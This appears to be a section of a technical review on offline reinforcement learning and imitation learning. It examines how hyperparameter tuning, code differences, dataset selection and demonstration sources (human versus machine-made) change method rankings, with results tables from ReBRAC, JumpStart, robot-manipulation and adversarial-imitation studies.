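Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether their new method, ReBRAC, was better than its predecessor, TD3+BC, or just better tuned. TD3+BC takes an ordinary online method and adds a penalty for actions that stray from the data. ReBRAC keeps this penalty and adds deeper networks, normalisation between the critic's layers, a separate penalty for the critic and, on some tasks, larger batches or a higher discount factor. The researchers tuned both methods on four seeds and tested them on new ones.

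| Method | Gym-MuJoCo | AntMaze | Adroit | All datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC, original settings | 63.4 | 18.5 | 52.3 | 52.2 |
| TD3+BC, tuned | 71.8 | 27.9 | 53.5 | 58.3 |
| ReBRAC | 80.6 | 75.3 | 58.0 | 72.2 |

Tuning TD3+BC closed about 30% of its overall gap with ReBRAC and half of the gap on Gym-MuJoCo. ReBRAC still led, but it had at least 15 settings to choose from in each group of tasks, while TD3+BC had fewer than ten.

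Some of ReBRAC's advantage also comes from a hyperparameter. For AntMaze, the researchers raised the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999. Without that change, ReBRAC's score there falls from 75.3 to 21.0. The same change lowered TD3+BC's score slightly, from 18.5 to 17.5, so someone who tuned only TD3+BC would have concluded that the discount factor didn't matter.

Tarasov and colleagues also retuned IQL and calculated best-of-k scores as Kurenkov and Kolesnikov recommend, with k the number of policies the user can test:

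| Tasks and method | 1 policy | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym-MuJoCo, IQL | 65.0 | 69.9 | 71.7 | 73.6 |
| Gym-MuJoCo, ReBRAC | 62.0 | 70.6 | 73.3 | 75.6 |
| Adroit, IQL | 53.1 | 53.5 | 53.7 | 54.1 |
| Adroit, ReBRAC | 44.1 | 53.2 | 56.1 | 58.6 |
| AntMaze, IQL | 29.8 | 38.0 | 43.1 | 53.2 |
| AntMaze, ReBRAC | 67.9 | 73.6 | 76.1 | 79.9 |

ReBRAC is better than IQL on AntMaze at every budget. On the other two groups, IQL is better for someone who can test only one policy, and ReBRAC for someone who can test three. The paper's comparison with CQL is weaker because the researchers copied CQL's scores from other papers.

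Differences in code probably mattered more than tuning on Adroit. TD3+BC averaged 10.4 in CORL but 52.3 in the ReBRAC paper, although both used the original method's settings as far as possible. Tuning then added only 1.2 points. If TD3+BC had scored 52.3 in CORL, it would have placed fourth of ten overall instead of last. Jackson and colleagues later reduced this problem by implementing many offline methods in one program, Unifloral, with a single shared set of hyperparameters.

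### Dataset choice as a rival explanation

Two papers can also disagree because they tested different datasets. JumpStart can isolate this effect, since its tuned scores stay fixed while the selection of datasets changes. Omi and colleagues drew 2,000 random subsets of the 57 continuous-control datasets at each of four sizes. They counted how often a method other than ACT came first on both summary measures:

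| Datasets in the subset | Different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |

With 25 datasets, the figure was about 10%. Two independent benchmarks would probably disagree more often, because every dataset in these subsets is also in the full collection. Choosing datasets to favour a method could change the ranking much more. Among the random subsets, the researchers found a subset of 10 datasets that put DT clearly first and a subset of 12 that put BCQ clearly first. The original evaluation of DT used 12 continuous-control datasets.

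How people or programs produced the recordings matters as well. The Adroit door task gives a direct comparison, because the robot hand and the goal stay the same:

| Source of the door recordings | ACT | DT |
|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Mixture that includes a cloned policy | 0.06 | 1.23 |
| Expert policy | 1.04 | 1.05 |

ACT wins easily on the human recordings and DT wins easily on the mixture, even though both methods had a large hyperparameter search on each dataset.

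Omi and colleagues then divided all 57 datasets into five groups by source and compared the groups' rankings. The average Kendall's tau was about 0.17, which means that two groups' rankings put about 58% of method pairs in the same order, on average. Random groups of the same sizes had a tau of about 0.26, or 63% of pairs. Most of the disagreement therefore also occurs with random groups, probably because four of the five groups contain only four to eight datasets.

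The remaining difference may not come from the data source either. All eight scripted datasets come from PointMaze tasks, and all six that combine a planner with a trained policy come from AntMaze tasks. BCQ's win on scripted data and its win on PointMaze are therefore the same result. Only the Adroit tasks allow a comparison of sources on the same task.

The best method for a dataset is still partly predictable. Omi and colleagues trained a model to suggest three methods from a dataset's properties, such as its source and episode length, and tested it on families of environments that were not in its training data. Its suggestions included the best method for 36 of the 57 datasets. The three methods with the highest average scores included the best one for 27.

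### Human and machine-made demonstrations

The 2021 study by Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, had already shown that the source of the data can reverse a ranking. They compared six methods on simulated robot-arm tasks, such as lifting a cube or putting a can in a bin. The machine-made recordings came from a reinforcement-learning agent at various stages of training, and the human ones came from people steering the robot with smartphones. These are the success rates in percent for plain cloning and BCQ:

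| Task | Machine-made: cloning / BCQ | Skilled operators: cloning / BCQ | Mixed-skill operators: cloning / BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 65 / 91 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Can | 65 / 75 | 95 / 89 | 86 / 63 |
| Square | – | 79 / 50 | 53 / 14 |
| Transport | – | 17 / 7 | 11 / 3 |
| Tool Hang | – | 29 / 0 | – |

BCQ performed best on both machine-made datasets but on none of the human ones. Poor tuning does not obviously explain this, because Mandlekar and colleagues chose separate settings for each of the three kinds of data. Separate settings mattered for BCQ because its optional component for adjusting proposed actions usually helped on machine-made data but drastically reduced performance on human data.

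The evidence against CQL is weaker. CQL succeeded in only 5% of attempts on Square when trained on the skilled operator's recordings, but the researchers had tuned it mainly on the machine-generated Lift data because it did poorly on the harder tasks. They did find, though, that the resulting settings also worked better elsewhere than the alternatives they tried.

One test was especially favorable to methods that use rewards. From each of 100 starting positions, an operator recorded one attempt that placed the can correctly and one that threw it out of reach. Only the reward labels distinguish success from failure, and cloning ignores them. Cloning still succeeded in 64% of its attempts, compared with 45% for BCQ and 6% for CQL.

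The reported success rates are too high because the researchers tested each policy 40 times during training, with 50 attempts per test, and reported the best result. A policy whose true success rate stayed at 50% throughout training would score about 65% this way if the tests were independent. The inflation is similar for methods with similar success rates, so it affects the reported rates more than the ranking. Picking the checkpoint by validation loss, or keeping the last one, gave results 10% to 100% worse.

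JumpStart's tuned results on seven human datasets fit this pattern, with the imitation methods ACT and VQ-BeT in the top two places. Both methods came from robotics research and can represent several ways of doing a task, which is useful when people do it differently.

### Components of adversarial imitation

Equal tuning also changed a conclusion about the parts of a method. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents to compare ways of building adversarial imitation methods. In their first large search, they varied 57 hyperparameters at random. They then removed the clearly poor options and varied 43 in a second search.

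Orsini and colleagues compared regularisers, which stop the discriminator from memorising the demonstrations. An earlier study had used one hyperparameter setting and concluded that a regulariser called the gradient penalty was necessary for good performance. Orsini and colleagues got excellent results on the same locomotion tasks without any regulariser, after tuning the discriminator's learning rate and input normalisation. Without a regulariser, the best discriminator learning rate was at least 100 times lower than the best rate for the agent, so a comparison that fixed the discriminator's rate at a more usual value would have made the regulariser look essential.

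Regularisers helped on harder tasks, and spectral normalisation was the best overall. Orsini and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling favours regularisers that work with most values of their own hyperparameters, so they repeated the comparison with the best values for each one. The order stayed the same. This ranking is more secure than the one for reward formulas, because the researchers dropped a formula called FAIRL from that comparison after the first search, although its inventors had warned that it was unusually sensitive to hyperparameters.

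The best reward formula depended on who gave the demonstrations. Let D be the probability that the discriminator assigns to a behaviour being the expert's. The two leading formulas were

$$r_{\text{AIRL}}=\ln D-\ln(1-D)\qquad\qquad r_{\text{GAIL}}=-\ln(1-D)$$

When the discriminator is 99% sure that behaviour is not the expert's, AIRL's formula gives a reward of −4.6 and GAIL's gives 0.01. AIRL's reward has no lower limit, so it heavily penalises anything the expert never does. AIRL's formula worked best with machine-made demonstrations, while GAIL's worked best with human ones.

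Orsini and colleagues suggest that the agents could not match the human demonstrations exactly, partly because people could stop when they considered the task finished, while the agents always had to continue for 200 steps. If so, a milder penalty would help. Both formulas were tuned with the same random search, so unequal tuning is an unlikely cause. However, the human demonstrations covered only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail.
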